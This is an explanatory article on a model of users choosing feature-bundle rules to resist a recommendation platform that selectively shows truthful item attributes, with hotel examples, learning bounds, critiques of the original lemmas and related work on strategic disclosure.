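The platform's choice of attributes does not change the user's decision. If μ is the true share of worthwhile items, accepting everything is correct with probability μ and declining everything with probability 1 − μ. With enough data she will pick the better of the two, so her payoff approaches max(μ, 1 − μ).

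Her only risk is that an unrepresentative record leads her to the wrong policy. Nair and colleagues bound this risk with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. They find that her payoff approaches the limit at a rate of 1/√m, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as much data. In the hotel example, μ is 1%, and the guarantee for a large enough record is

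√m / (2 + √m) × (1 − ε/2).

With ε = 0.02, this comes to 90% after 400 past items and 97% after 10,000, and it tends to 99%. The theorem applies only to records of more than 196 items, which is more hotels than most people will ever stay in. But the bound is very conservative when only 1% of hotels are worthwhile. In that case, someone who follows the majority of her first five stays will almost certainly decline every hotel after that, and so be right 99% of the time.

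The theorem also assumes that her record is a random sample of the items on offer. Real guests learn the true worth of only the hotels they book, and the platform's listings influence which ones they book. A guest whose past stays were mostly good because she chose them carefully could wrongly conclude that she should accept everything.

When the platform shows one attribute, the user in the hotel example has only four possible choice rules (leaving aside random choice), so they are all easy to compare.

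| Choice rule | Correct decisions | Platform's acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a balcony, decline noise (naive) | 2% | 99% |
| Decline everything (agnostic) | 99% | 0% |
| Accept everything | 1% | 100% |
| Accept noise, decline a balcony | 0% | 99% |

The best rule available to users is to decline everything. The platform can show anything about a noisy hotel that it can show about a quiet one with a balcony, so no rule lets users accept the quiet hotel and decline the noisy one.

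A more sophisticated user would do no better in this example if the platform moved first, as in the persuasion model of *Less Rational, More Transparent*. The platform's best policy against a fully rational user is to put one badge on every product above a quality cutoff, set low enough that she is only just willing to buy a badged product. If all mistakes count equally, the platform would badge the worthwhile 1% of hotels and another 1% that are not worthwhile. A badged hotel is then as likely to be worthwhile as not, so she accepts all the badged hotels if she resolves ties in the platform's favour, and her decision is right for 99% of all hotels. The platform gets 2% acceptance from her, compared with 99% from the naive user.

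The agnostic user stays safe by giving up all the information in the listing. In the example, she never books the one hotel in a hundred that she would have enjoyed, though this lowers her score by only one percentage point. Her guarantee is weakest when good and bad items are equally common, because max(μ, 1 − μ) is then one half, which is no better than guessing.

Taking the listing at face value can even be the better policy. In the same example, the naive user's score is ε and the agnostic user's limit, for ε below 1, is 1 − ε/2, so the naive user does better when ε exceeds two-thirds. With ε = 0.8, 40% of hotels have only a balcony, 40% have only street noise, and 20% have both. The naive user is right about the first two groups and scores 80%, while the agnostic user declines everything and scores 60%. The listing is informative here because most of the bad hotels have no balcony to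 show. A strategic user looks through her past stays for attributes, like the balcony here, that good hotels have and bad ones lack, and insists on seeing them before she books.

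## How users can respond by choosing feature bundles

A user who distrusts the platform can still learn something from a listing if she decides in advance what it must show. In Nair and colleagues' model, the strategic user chooses one or more *feature bundles*, small sets of attributes, and accepts an item only if its listing shows every attribute in at least one bundle. Suppose her only bundle is a balcony and a sea view. She books any hotel whose listing shows both, and declines one whose listing shows a balcony, a pool and breakfast. The second hotel may also have a sea view, but a platform that wanted her booking would have shown it.

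The platform still decides what to display, but a truthful platform can show a whole bundle only for a hotel that has every feature in it. The user's choice of bundles therefore determines which hotels the platform can sell her.

All her bundles contain the same number of attributes, the *bundle size* k. k can't exceed k2, the most attributes the platform may show, because a larger bundle wouldn't fit in any listing. It can be smaller than k1, the fewest the platform may show, in which case she ignores the extra attributes.

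Some shoppers already choose in roughly this way. Dzyabura (2012), in *Essays on Modeling and Measurement of Consumers' Decision Strategies*, describes interviews with 38 car buyers about which of 100 real cars they would consider. Most decided within seconds, and 76% used rules in which a car's strengths could not make up for its weaknesses. They typically required several features at once, and some had more than one acceptable combination. One buyer would consider either a car with good styling, a roomy interior and excellent mileage, or a "hotrod", which usually lacks both the room and the mileage.

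In a follow-up study of handheld GPS devices, Dzyabura found that methods based on short rules of this form were better than ten competing methods at predicting which devices people would consider. One competitor, which added up points for each feature, came close on one of the two measures. The shoppers judged full product profiles, so the study supports the idea that people can think in bundles, but not that they use bundles to defend themselves against a platform that selects what they see.

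### Why any choice rule comes down to bundles

A user could choose a more flexible rule than a bundle, such as one that awards points for everything she sees or one that allows exceptions. Once the platform has adjusted its listings to that rule, she accepts the same items as she would under some bundle rule.

Suppose a user gives 2 points for a balcony, 2 for a sea view and 1 for a pool, subtracts 4 for street noise, and books a hotel if the total is at least 3. The platform can show her one or two of a hotel's attributes. She books only if it shows a balcony and a sea view, a balcony and a pool, or a sea view and a pool. If a hotel has any of these pairs, the platform shows one and she books. Her penalty for noise never affects the outcome, because the platform can leave noise out. She would book exactly the same hotels if she stopped using points and used the three pairs as her bundles.

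The same argument works for any other rule. The platform needs only one permitted representation that the user would accept, so a list of all such representations has the same effect as the rule.

If the sets on the list differ in size, she can pad the short ones to match. Suppose she will accept any castle, and otherwise wants both a balcony and a sea view. She can replace "castle" with every pair that includes it, such as castle and pool or castle and breakfast. She will still accept any castle with at least one other attribute, because it has one of these pairs.

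Nair and colleagues state a lemma that every choice rule has an equivalent of this kind, with k no larger than k2. Their proof omits the padding, and the lemma holds only if every item has at least k attributes. This condition is easy to meet in practice because hotels have dozens of attributes and listings show only a few.

Their formal version uses *k-order rules*. A k-order rule gives a weight w to every set of at most k attributes. The user adds up the weights of all such sets inside the representation z and accepts if the total is positive:

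h(z) = sign( Σ w(z′) ), summed over all z′ ⊆ z with |z′| ≤ k

With k = 1, this is a points system like the one above, with the weight of the empty set as the threshold. With k = 2, pairs of features also have weights, so a balcony and a sea view together can count for more than the sum of their separate weights.

A bundle rule is a k-order rule with only two weights. Each bundle gets a large positive weight a₊, and every other set gets the same small negative weight a₋, between −1 and 0. The positive weight is larger than the number of non-empty sets of up to k attributes that an item can contain, so one bundle outweighs all the item's other sets. For hotels with three attributes and k = 2, that number is six, so a user could choose a₊ = 7 and a₋ = −0.5. A hotel with a balcony, a sea view and a pool contains seven sets of at most two attributes, counting the empty set. If her only bundle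 is balcony and sea view, this hotel scores 7 − (6 × 0.5) = 4, and she accepts it. A three-attribute hotel without the bundle scores 7 × (−0.5) = −3.5, and she declines it.

### What she accepts after the platform has replied

The user applies her rule to listings, but she cares about which hotels she ends up booking. The *induced rule* describes which full items she accepts and rejects once the platform has responded to her choice rule. The central theorem of Nair and colleagues states that, under a bundle rule, she accepts an item exactly when the full item contains one of her bundles.

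The proof has two directions:

- If she accepts an item, its listing showed a whole bundle. The listing is truthful, so the item has every attribute in that bundle.
- If an item contains one of her bundles, the platform can show that bundle, which fits because k is at most k2. If the display requires more attributes, the platform adds others that the item has. She ignores them and accepts.

In terms of weights, the induced rule f uses the same w as the choice rule h, and only the set being examined changes:

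f(x) = sign( Σ w(z) ), summed over all z ⊆ x with |z| ≤ k

A bundle rule therefore gives the same answer whether the user sees the complete description or only the features that a self-interested platform has chosen to show. Most other rules do not. The user who subtracts 4 points for street noise believes she is avoiding noisy hotels, but the platform's selection of features cancels that part of her rule.

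### Learning from whole hotels

The theorem also removes a difficulty in learning which bundles to use. A user learning from experience would normally test a possible rule on her past hotels and count the mistakes. But the platform would have shown her different listings under a different rule, so she can't test a new rule on the listings she saw. For each rule, she would have to work out what the platform would have shown for every hotel.

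With bundle rules, a user can test a set of bundles without the old listings or a simulation of the platform. She checks whether each hotel she has stayed at contained one of the bundles, using what she learned during her stay.

There are still far too many possible rules to test one at a time. A hotel with thirty attributes contains 435 pairs, and since a user may adopt or reject each pair, those alone give 2^435 possible rules. The algorithm of Nair and colleagues avoids this by judging each bundle separately:

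1. List every bundle of k attributes that appears in any past item.
2. Go through the bad items and discard every bundle that appears in one of them.
3. Keep the remaining bundles, all of which appear in at least one good item.

From then on, the user accepts a listing if it shows any of the bundles she kept.

A user can judge each bundle separately because if she uses one found in a bad item, the platform can show her that bundle to get her to choose the item, whatever other bundles she uses. Keeping a bundle found only in good items can't cause a mistake on her record. If any set of k-attribute bundles classifies the whole record correctly, the algorithm will find such a set.

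The method resembles one of the oldest in the theory of machine learning. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out a framework for studying what a computer can learn efficiently from examples. One of Valiant's algorithms learns rules that require several conditions to hold, each of which is met when at least one of up to k simple statements is true. A blog post named after Valiant's paper, *A theory of the learnable* (2018), compares the algorithm to a sieve because it begins with every possible condition and strikes out those that an example fails to satisfy. Nair and colleagues' algorithm similarly strikes out bundles that bad items contain. Their main addition is a proof that this simple method still works when the platform chooses what the user sees.

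The running time is proportional to m × C(n, k), where m is the number of past items, n is the largest number of attributes an item can have, and C(n, k) is the number of bundles of size k that can be formed from n attributes. For hotels with thirty attributes, the number of bundles to check grows as follows.

| Bundle size | Bundles in one hotel | Bundles in 100 hotels, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
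| 1 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 435 | 43,500 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 406,000 |
| 5 | 142,506 | about 14 million |
| 10 | about 30 million | about 3 billion |

A computer can process bundles of two or three attributes almost instantly, but bundles of ten take much more computation. The computing time depends mainly on the length of each hotel's description, not the length of the platform's full amenity list, because the algorithm looks only at bundles that occur in the record. This advantage disappears when the record is very large. Nair and colleagues show that an algorithm with complete information has to consider every possible bundle, because any of them could be the one that matters. A list of 400 attributes contains more than ten million bundles of three.

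A person without a computer can use a rough version of the method by asking which combinations of features her good stays had and her bad ones lacked. With or without a computer, she needs to know every relevant feature of the places she has stayed. If she never noticed that a bad hotel had a balcony, she may keep a bundle that she should have discarded.

### Four hotels

Suppose a user values balconies and sea views at +2 each. She values a pool and breakfast at −1.5 each, because the pool attracts noisy crowds and the hotel adds a compulsory charge for breakfast. She has stayed in four hotels, and the platform may show one or two attributes of each.

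| Hotel | Attributes | Value to her | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Balcony, sea view, pool | +2.5 | Yes |
| B | Balcony, sea view, breakfast | +2.5 | Yes |
| C | Balcony, pool, breakfast | −1 | No |
| D | Sea view, pool, breakfast | −1 | No |

If she sets k = 2, the algorithm starts with six pairs. Hotel C eliminates three of them and hotel D eliminates another two.

| Pair | Good hotels with it | Bad hotels with it | Result |
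|---|---|---|---|
| Balcony and sea view | A, B | None | Kept |
| Balcony and pool | A | C | Discarded |
| Balcony and breakfast | B | C | Discarded |
| Sea view and pool | A | D | Discarded |
| Sea view and breakfast | B | D | Discarded |
| Pool and breakfast | None | C, D | Discarded |

She now insists on seeing both a balcony and a sea view. The platform can show this pair for A and B but not for C or D, so all four of her decisions are correct.

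With k = 1, she can require individual attributes but not combinations. If she requires a balcony, the platform shows her the balcony at A, B and C, and she wrongly accepts C. If she requires a sea view, she wrongly accepts D. If she accepts hotels with either attribute, she wrongly accepts both C and D. Adding the pool or breakfast to her list doesn't help, so she can make at most three correct decisions out of four.

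A naive user with the same tastes accepts all four hotels, because each has a balcony or a sea view, and either feature looks good by itself.

| Way of choosing | Hotels accepted | Correct decisions | Platform's acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A, B, C, D | 2 of 4 | 4 |
| Balcony (k = 1) | A, B, C | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| Balcony and sea view (k = 2) | A, B | 4 of 4 | 2 |

The platform loses only the acceptances that were mistakes. It still sells both good hotels to the user who requires the pair.

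If the platform could show three attributes, the user could also set k = 3. Each hotel would then be a single bundle, and the algorithm would keep the bundles for A and B. She would again get all four right, but she would have memorised two hotels instead of learning what they had in common. She would decline a new hotel with a balcony, a sea view and a sauna, while the user with the two-attribute bundle would accept it.

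### When no set of bundles fits

With k = 1, the algorithm does worse on the four hotels than the best single-attribute rule. Hotels C and D together have all four attributes, so the algorithm discards all of them. The user then declines every hotel and is right about two, whereas requiring a balcony would have made her right about three.

This happens because the algorithm's guarantee depends on a condition called *realizability*: there must be some set of k-attribute bundles such that an item is worthwhile to the user exactly when it contains at least one of them. She can test this on her own record by checking that every good item contains at least one k-attribute bundle that appears in no bad item. The four hotels pass with k = 2, because A and B share a pair that C and D lack, but not with k = 1. If a good item has no bundles left after the discarding step, no set of k-attribute bundles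 fits her record perfectly.

Learning theory often begins with an assumption of this sort. Servedio's (2025) survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives two reasons for it. There has to be some pattern to learn, since nobody can predict labels that come from coin tosses. The pattern also has to be simple enough to learn with limited data and computing time.

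The assumption is convenient for theory but hard to meet when choosing hotels. Suppose that one in ten hotels with a balcony and a sea view is bad for some other reason. Accepting every hotel with both attributes would still be well worth doing, since nine in ten are good. But the algorithm discards the pair the first time it appears in a bad hotel. After ten stays at randomly chosen hotels with both attributes, there is a 65% chance that the algorithm has discarded the pair.

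A more forgiving user could keep a bundle if most of the hotels that contain it are good. That would be sensible for a single bundle, but she can't judge several bundles separately, because two may bring in the same bad hotel and she should count that mistake only once. She also gives up the algorithm's guarantee. Nair and colleagues note that even for the standard problem of separating good cases from bad with a straight line, finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard when no rule is perfect, which means no known method is fast in every case.

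### Defects that no bundle can screen out

Even with unlimited data and computing power, the user cannot judge some hotels correctly. Suppose she accepts a hotel after seeing a particular listing, and the hotel then gains another attribute, such as street noise. The old listing is still truthful and still fits on the display, so the platform can show it again and she will accept again. Adding an attribute can therefore never turn acceptance into rejection.

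This holds for every fixed choice rule, whether or not she states it in terms of bundles. This is why declining everything was the best policy in the earlier example, where most hotels with a balcony were also noisy.

The problem would appear in the four-hotel example if the user also stayed at hotel E, which has a balcony, a sea view, a pool and street noise. If noise is worth −4 to her, E is worth −1.5. E contains every bundle that hotel A contains, so no bundle size will let her accept A and decline E. Her old rule of accepting hotels with a balcony and a sea view would get four of the five hotels right. With k = 2, the algorithm would eliminate that pair because of E and have no pairs left, so she would decline all five hotels and be right about only three.

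The limit also arises when people hide information from an institution. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) consider American college applicants, who can take the SAT, the ACT or both. Applicants who took both tests can report only their better score, and the college can't tell them from applicants who took just one. Suppose the college wants to admit people who took only the ACT and did well, but not people who did well on the ACT and badly on the SAT. It can't separate the two groups, because the second can leave out their SAT scores. In the paper's example, the college makes the fewest mistakes by admitting everyone with a high SAT score and nobody else. It therefore rejects good applicants who took only the ACT, just as a quiet hotel can lose a booking because noisy hotels can present themselves in the same way.

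Krishnaswamy and colleagues also arrive at a rule much like a set of bundles. They show that applicants have no reason to hide anything if the college uses one or more tests, each based on a fixed set of features, and admits anyone who passes at least one. An applicant who leaves out any feature in a test's set fails that test. Tests and bundles both require a complete set, but a test can also depend on the applicant's scores, whereas a bundle records only whether each attribute is present.

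The college has an advantage over the hotel user in finding the best rule when no rule is perfect. Krishnaswamy and colleagues assign each possible kind of applicant to "accept" or "decline" and add up the loss from mistakes, but the college must accept anyone who could get in by hiding something. Finding the best rule is then a minimum-cut problem, a standard network problem that computers can solve in time that grows manageably with the number of kinds of applicant. The method assumes that applicants can report as many features as they like. A hotel listing with three slots doesn't meet this assumption, since the best rule might require the user to see five attributes at once.

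A user can get around a hidden defect only if good hotels have some attribute that bad ones lack. Dzyabura describes a hypothetical GPS shopper who accepts a black-and-white screen as long as the price is below the highest on offer, $399. A platform can defeat this condition if it can leave out the price. But if "under $399" is an attribute that the platform can show, and can't truthfully show for a $399 device, the shopper can bundle it with the black-and-white screen. A light sleeper could do the same with a "quiet room" label, if someone reliably certifies that the room is quiet.

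## How much users gain, and what the platform gains

A user who insists on feature bundles can still choose badly, either because her bundles are too simple to describe what she likes or because she has stayed in too few hotels to learn the right bundles. Nair and colleagues measure these two problems separately. *Approximation error* is the share of decisions she would get wrong even with the best possible bundles of her chosen size. *Estimation error* is the extra share she gets wrong because she learned her bundles from a limited record. If she would be wrong about 5% of hotels with the best pairs of attributes, and is wrong about 12% with the pairs she has learned, her approximation error is 5% and her estimation error is 7%.

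In symbols, let ε(h) be the share of wrong decisions under choice rule h once the platform has responded. If ĥ is the rule she has learned and h* is the best rule with the same bundle size, then

ε(ĥ) = ε(h*) + [ε(ĥ) − ε(h*)]

Larger bundles can reduce the first term, but there are many more of them to choose from, so the second term tends to grow.

### How complex a user's tastes are

The *complexity* of a user's tastes, written ℓ*, is the smallest bundle size ℓ that can describe them exactly. A size ℓ can do this if there is a list of ℓ-attribute sets such that an item is worthwhile if and only if it contains at least one set on the list.

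Complexity depends on how many features a user needs together, not on how many she likes. Someone who enjoys any hotel with a pool, a sauna or a castle tower has tastes of complexity 1, however many such features she likes. The user in the four-hotel example, who wanted both a balcony and a sea view, has tastes of complexity 2. A wheelchair user who needs a step-free entrance, wide doors and a roll-in shower has tastes of complexity 3.

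If a user's bundle size k is at least ℓ*, her approximation error is zero. As before, provided every hotel has at least k attributes, the platform can show one of her bundles for every worthwhile hotel and for no other. Raising k above ℓ* doesn't help her, because she would have more bundles to learn and already makes no mistakes.

She also gains nothing from a k above k2, since bundles of that size never fit in a listing. If her tastes are more complex than the display allows, and every possible item turns up now and then, no bundle size reduces her error to zero. Nair and colleagues word their corollary on this case as if the error "weakly increases with k", but their inequality and proof show that the error never rises as k increases towards k2.

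Some tastes have no ℓ* at all, because no bundle can screen out a defect like street noise in an otherwise good hotel.

### Do small bundles bring most of the benefit?

Nair and colleagues conclude that "even minimal learning can help significantly". They base this partly on a lemma showing that, for one specially constructed value function, as k increases the approximation error falls steeply at first and then levels off. They illustrate it with 400 possible attributes, 30 attributes per item and a display limit of 10, and assume that every possible item is equally common. They conjecture that the pattern holds more widely.

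The construction picks out ten special attributes. An item with none of them is always bad. Among items with any particular combination of them, three-quarters are good. The proof takes the best rule for bundle size k to be accepting every item with at least k of the ten, and gives its error as

¼ × Pr[the item has at least k of the ten]

This comes to 13.6% for k = 1, 4.2% for k = 2 and 0.8% for k = 3. But the formula counts only the bad items that the user accepts, not the good items that she now declines because they have too few of the ten attributes.

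| Bundle size | Bad items accepted | Good items declined | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 0% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 38.5% | 39.3% |

With both kinds of mistake included, the rule gets worse as k increases. It can't be the best rule for k = 2, because a user could accept every pair that includes at least one special attribute and keep the error at 13.6%. So the proof doesn't show that the error falls the way the lemma describes.

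Larger bundles can still help a great deal, as a simpler invented example shows. A user enjoys a hotel if and only if it has a balcony, a sea view and a quiet room. Each feature appears independently in 90% of hotels, so 72.9% of hotels are worthwhile. If she accepts every hotel, she makes the right choice 72.9% of the time. Insisting on one feature raises this to 82.9%, on two to 91.9%, and on all three to 100%. The gains shrink only slightly, from 10 percentage points to 9 and then 8.1, so a user who stopped at one feature would miss most of the benefit.

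### Why a platform can gain by showing less

A higher k2 gives a platform room to show more attributes. This should help the platform by giving it more listings to choose from, but it also lets users insist on larger bundles. Nair and colleagues argue that the second effect can outweigh the first, in which case the platform earns more by limiting itself to a smaller display.

The proof reuses the rule from the flawed lemma, but the example of the balcony, sea view and quiet room supports the same point. The table gives the results when each feature is common and when it is rare, assuming the user has enough experience to use the best rule available.

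| Most attributes shown (k2) | Each feature in 90% of hotels: correct decisions | Each feature in 90% of hotels: acceptances | Each feature in 40% of hotels: correct decisions | Each feature in 40% of hotels: acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 90% | 93.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 81% | 93.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 72.9% | 100% | 6.4% |

When the features a user needs are common, the platform does best with one slot. A hotel with a balcony probably has the other two features as well, so the user accepts any hotel that shows a balcony, including some that lack the other features. With three slots, she can insist on seeing all three features, and the platform loses the sales of hotels that lack any of them.

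When the features are rare, the platform does best with three slots. Only 6.4% of hotels have all three features, and even a hotel that shows two of them is more likely to be bad than good. With fewer than three slots, the user's best policy is to decline every hotel, so the platform sells her nothing.

Nair and colleagues say their result is true "in a worst-case sense", meaning that it holds for at least one combination of tastes and items. Their corollary, "For the system, lower k2 is better", is not a general rule, because a smaller display helps the platform only if users still find the shorter listing good enough to accept.

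The minimum number of attributes, k1, makes no difference to a user with bundles or to the agnostic user, but the naive user can be worse off when k1 is low.

Nair and colleagues also consider users whose scoring is *subadditive*, which means that a set of attributes never scores more than the sum of its parts. One example is a user who adds up the value of everything she sees and accepts if the total is positive. Any listing she would accept contains a listing of exactly k1 attributes that she would also accept, because the whole could not score above zero if all the smaller ones scored zero or less. Her rule therefore works like one with bundles of size k1. If the platform must show at least three attributes, her rule is as discriminating as some set of three-attribute bundles, without her having to think in bundles.

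### How much experience a user needs

For estimation error, Nair and colleagues give a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse a learned rule can do on new items than the best rule of its kind. Let B be the number of possible bundles of size k and m the number of past items. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε(ĥ) − ε(h*) ≤ √( [c × B × log(B/ϵ) + log(1/δ)] / m )

The theorem does not give the value of the constant c or define ϵ. The bound relies on the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. This is the size of the largest group of items that the rules can sort into good and bad in every possible way. For rules with bundles of size k, the VC dimension is at most B.

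B depends on the platform's full list of attributes. A list of 400 attributes has 400 bundles of size 1, 79,800 of size 2 and 10,586,800 of size 3. If we ignore the logarithms, the bound therefore requires about 200 times as much experience for pairs as for single attributes, and about 133 times as much for triples as for pairs.

A simpler textbook result shows how many stays are enough. If a user chooses from R possible rules and finds one that fits her whole record, she can be 95% confident that it will be right about at least 90% of new hotels once she has had (ln R + ln 20) / 0.1 stays. With B bundles, each of which she can keep or discard, R is 2^B.

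| Attributes on the list | Bundle size | Possible bundles | Stays that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | about 2,800 |
| 400 | 2 | 79,800 | about 553,000 |
| 400 | 3 | 10,586,800 | about 73 million |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | about 170 |
| 20 | 2 | 190 | about 1,350 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,140 | about 7,900 |

These numbers are enough for any user's tastes and any mix of hotels, so a particular user may need far fewer. They still suggest that nobody will learn three-attribute bundles from scratch on a list of 400. A user can help herself most by deciding in advance which twenty attributes could matter.

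Real people also know a good deal about their tastes before they travel. A wheelchair user, for example, knows she needs a step-free entrance before she has had any bad stays. In the model, the naive user knows her own tastes perfectly, but the strategic user has to work out her bundles from a record of good and bad stays. The model therefore probably overstates how much experience a sensible person needs.

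### Who loses from a small display

A limited display affects users unequally. If a listing has room for two attributes, a user who needs only a balcony and a sea view can be right every time with enough experience. A user who also needs a quiet room cannot, and in the example with common features she will be wrong about 8.1% of hotels however much she travels. She also needs larger bundles, which take longer to learn.

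Nair and colleagues describe the users who lose out as "fringe users with eclectic tastes" and treat their loss as a question of fairness. But users with ordinary needs can lose out too, since many families need a cot, a kitchen and a ground-floor room together. A platform can reduce the problem by combining several attributes into one reliable label. If "wheelchair accessible" guarantees that the entrance, doors and shower are all accessible, a need of complexity 3 becomes one of complexity 1.

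Nair and colleagues also argue that the interests of the two sides partly align, because both can benefit when users choose by simple rules. The user benefits because she can learn a simple rule quickly, while the platform benefits because the rule leads her to accept hotels she would rather have declined. In the example with common features, cutting the display from three slots to one brings the platform about 17 more acceptances per hundred hotels, all of them mistakes by the user. Interests can align more fully in settings where the platform is trying to learn what the user likes. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives an example of such a setting in which both sides do better when the user chooses her clicks strategically.

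### What the payoff leaves out

All these results measure the user's success by her share of correct decisions. Nir Rosenfeld, who co-developed the 2022 model, has since criticised this kind of measure. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), he and Xu point out that maximising accuracy amounts to choosing a measure of welfare in which every correct decision is worth the same to everyone. They suggest instead weighting each correct decision by its value to the user.

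The weights given to good and bad stays can reverse the advice. Suppose the user who needs three features gains 1 unit from a good stay and loses 10 from a bad one. With common features and two slots, her most accurate rule is right about 91.9% of hotels. Per hundred hotels, she gains 72.9 units from good stays and loses 81 from bad ones, a net loss of 8.1. She would do better to decline every hotel, even though that is right only 27.1% of the time.

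When the bundle-learning algorithm can't fit the record perfectly, it misses good hotels but accepts none of the bad ones on the record. This is more cautious than the payoff requires, but it suits someone for whom a bad stay is much worse than missing a good one.

A user choosing a hotel should click freely and save her strict bundles for the booking. Gu and Wang's *Consumer Online Search with Partially Revealed Information* describes search platforms as having an outer page of results, which shows attributes the platform selects, and an inner page, which shows all of a product's attributes. Nair and colleagues' model has only the outer page. If accepting in that model means clicking, a user who wrongly accepts wastes a minute of reading, but one who wrongly declines may never see a hotel she would have loved.

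The model also leaves out comparisons and prices. In the model, the user accepts or declines each hotel separately and can accept as many as she likes. But a real traveller who needs one room for one weekend loses little by declining nine good hotels if she books the tenth. In the model, neither the hotel nor the platform can raise the price once a user has shown that she will pay for a balcony.

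Users can also leave the platform, which could overturn the result about small displays. In the example with common features, 19% of the hotels that a user accepts are bad if the platform shows one attribute, 10% if it shows two, and none if it shows three. If she leaves for good after one bad stay, the platform gets an average of about five bookings from her when it shows one attribute and ten when it shows two. When it shows three, she never leaves for this reason.

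### How realistic the assumptions are

The model assumes that a user follows a fixed rule and that the platform knows it. She may have little reason to hide the rule, though whether she can credibly commit to it is a separate problem. If the platform didn't know that she was looking for a balcony and a sea view, it might show her the pool instead, and she would decline a hotel that she wanted. If her bundles fit her tastes exactly, secrecy can only make her miss good hotels, but if they let in some bad hotels, secrecy would also spare her some of those. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the reverse situation, in which an institution conceals its classifier from the people it judges. It calls the resulting difference in prediction error the "price of opacity".

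A more serious problem is that the strategic user, like the agnostic one, learns only about hotels she has accepted, which can lead her to the wrong bundles. For example, she may have booked only hotels with a sea view, and found that those with a pool were good and the others bad. With k = 1, the algorithm discards the sea view and keeps the pool. The platform can then use the pool to sell her hotels with no sea view, which she has never tried.

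It is also doubtful that many users think this far ahead. According to *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a survey of research on recommendation platforms, users are likely to behave mostly non-strategically and to show "extreme bounded rationality" about the system as a whole.

### Tests of the model

Nair and colleagues prove theorems and report no experiment with people. Later research has tested parts of the idea, but not whether bundle rules protect real users from a platform that adapts to them. Nahum and colleagues cite Nair and colleagues' model but study a platform that chooses representations to improve welfare, which removes the conflict between the platform and its users.

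*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests how omission affects simulated shoppers. The shoppers did worse only when the experimenter explicitly told the AI questioning them to leave out a rival product's important attribute. A mild commercial incentive had no effect. The shoppers' preferences were invented, and every product category used the same choice between two products with three features, so the study can't show how much real people would lose.

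The closest test with people had them choose AI systems rather than hotels. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave participants three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, participants could do the task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were "lemons", the economists' term for goods whose poor quality the buyer can't see. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and one group saw both.

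Participants who saw neither score used the systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from round to round. This weakens the case that users can protect themselves by learning from experience. Showing only the accuracy score helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but it helped less when most systems were lemons.

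Erlei and colleagues hid the same score throughout, whereas a strategic platform would choose what to hide for each system. Their results therefore show how well people use incomplete information, but don't measure how well they resist manipulation. Even participants who saw both scores did not choose as the model's ideal user would. They avoided the lemons, but handed only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and ended up around 20% worse off than if they had handed over all of them.

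## What users can infer from what is left out

A light sleeper who sees no mention of noise in a hotel listing could assume that the hotel is noisy. If every guest did this, quiet hotels would have a strong reason to advertise that they are quiet, and only noisy hotels would not mention noise. Two 1981 papers developed this argument. It fails when a listing has too little room for everything a good hotel could show, but users can still make some of these inferences if they decide in advance what a listing has to contain.

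### How silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a box that holds between zero and a hundred apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who promises nothing must have an empty box.

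Suppose an inspector has scored hotels for quiet from 1 (noisy) to 5 (silent), and each score is equally common. Hotels can publish their scores for free, and guests pay more for a quieter room. At first, guests assume that a hotel with no published score has an average score.

| Step | Scores of hotels that have not published | Score guests expect from them | Hotels that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
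| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | None |

Economists call this process *unravelling*. At each step, the best of the hotels that haven't published their scores do so, and guests then expect less of the rest. Guests end up knowing every score, including that of the one hotel that never published.

Grossman shows that this can happen even when the seller has no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best policy is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

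The unravelling argument requires that disclosure is free, that buyers can check it, and that they know the seller has the information. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Differences in taste can also stop the unravelling. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, a firm may stay silent about quality even if disclosure costs nothing.

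### When silence may only mean lack of room

If a listing has only three slots, a quiet hotel may leave out its noise level because it has three better things to show. Milgrom also studies this case, assuming the buyer can take in only k of the N facts. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. If a two-slot listing shows a score of 9 for location and 7 for breakfast, a guest can infer that the score for quiet is at most 7. It could still be 1.

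The listing becomes even less informative when the platform has a great many facts to choose from. The table illustrates this with the urn experiment of Farina and colleagues, in which 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn carried an A. It assumes that the sender always shows the three best balls.

| Balls to choose from | Red urn: chance of having three As to show | Yellow urn: chance of having three As to show | Chance that the urn is red if the sender shows three As |
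|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 7% | 93% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 89% | 53% |

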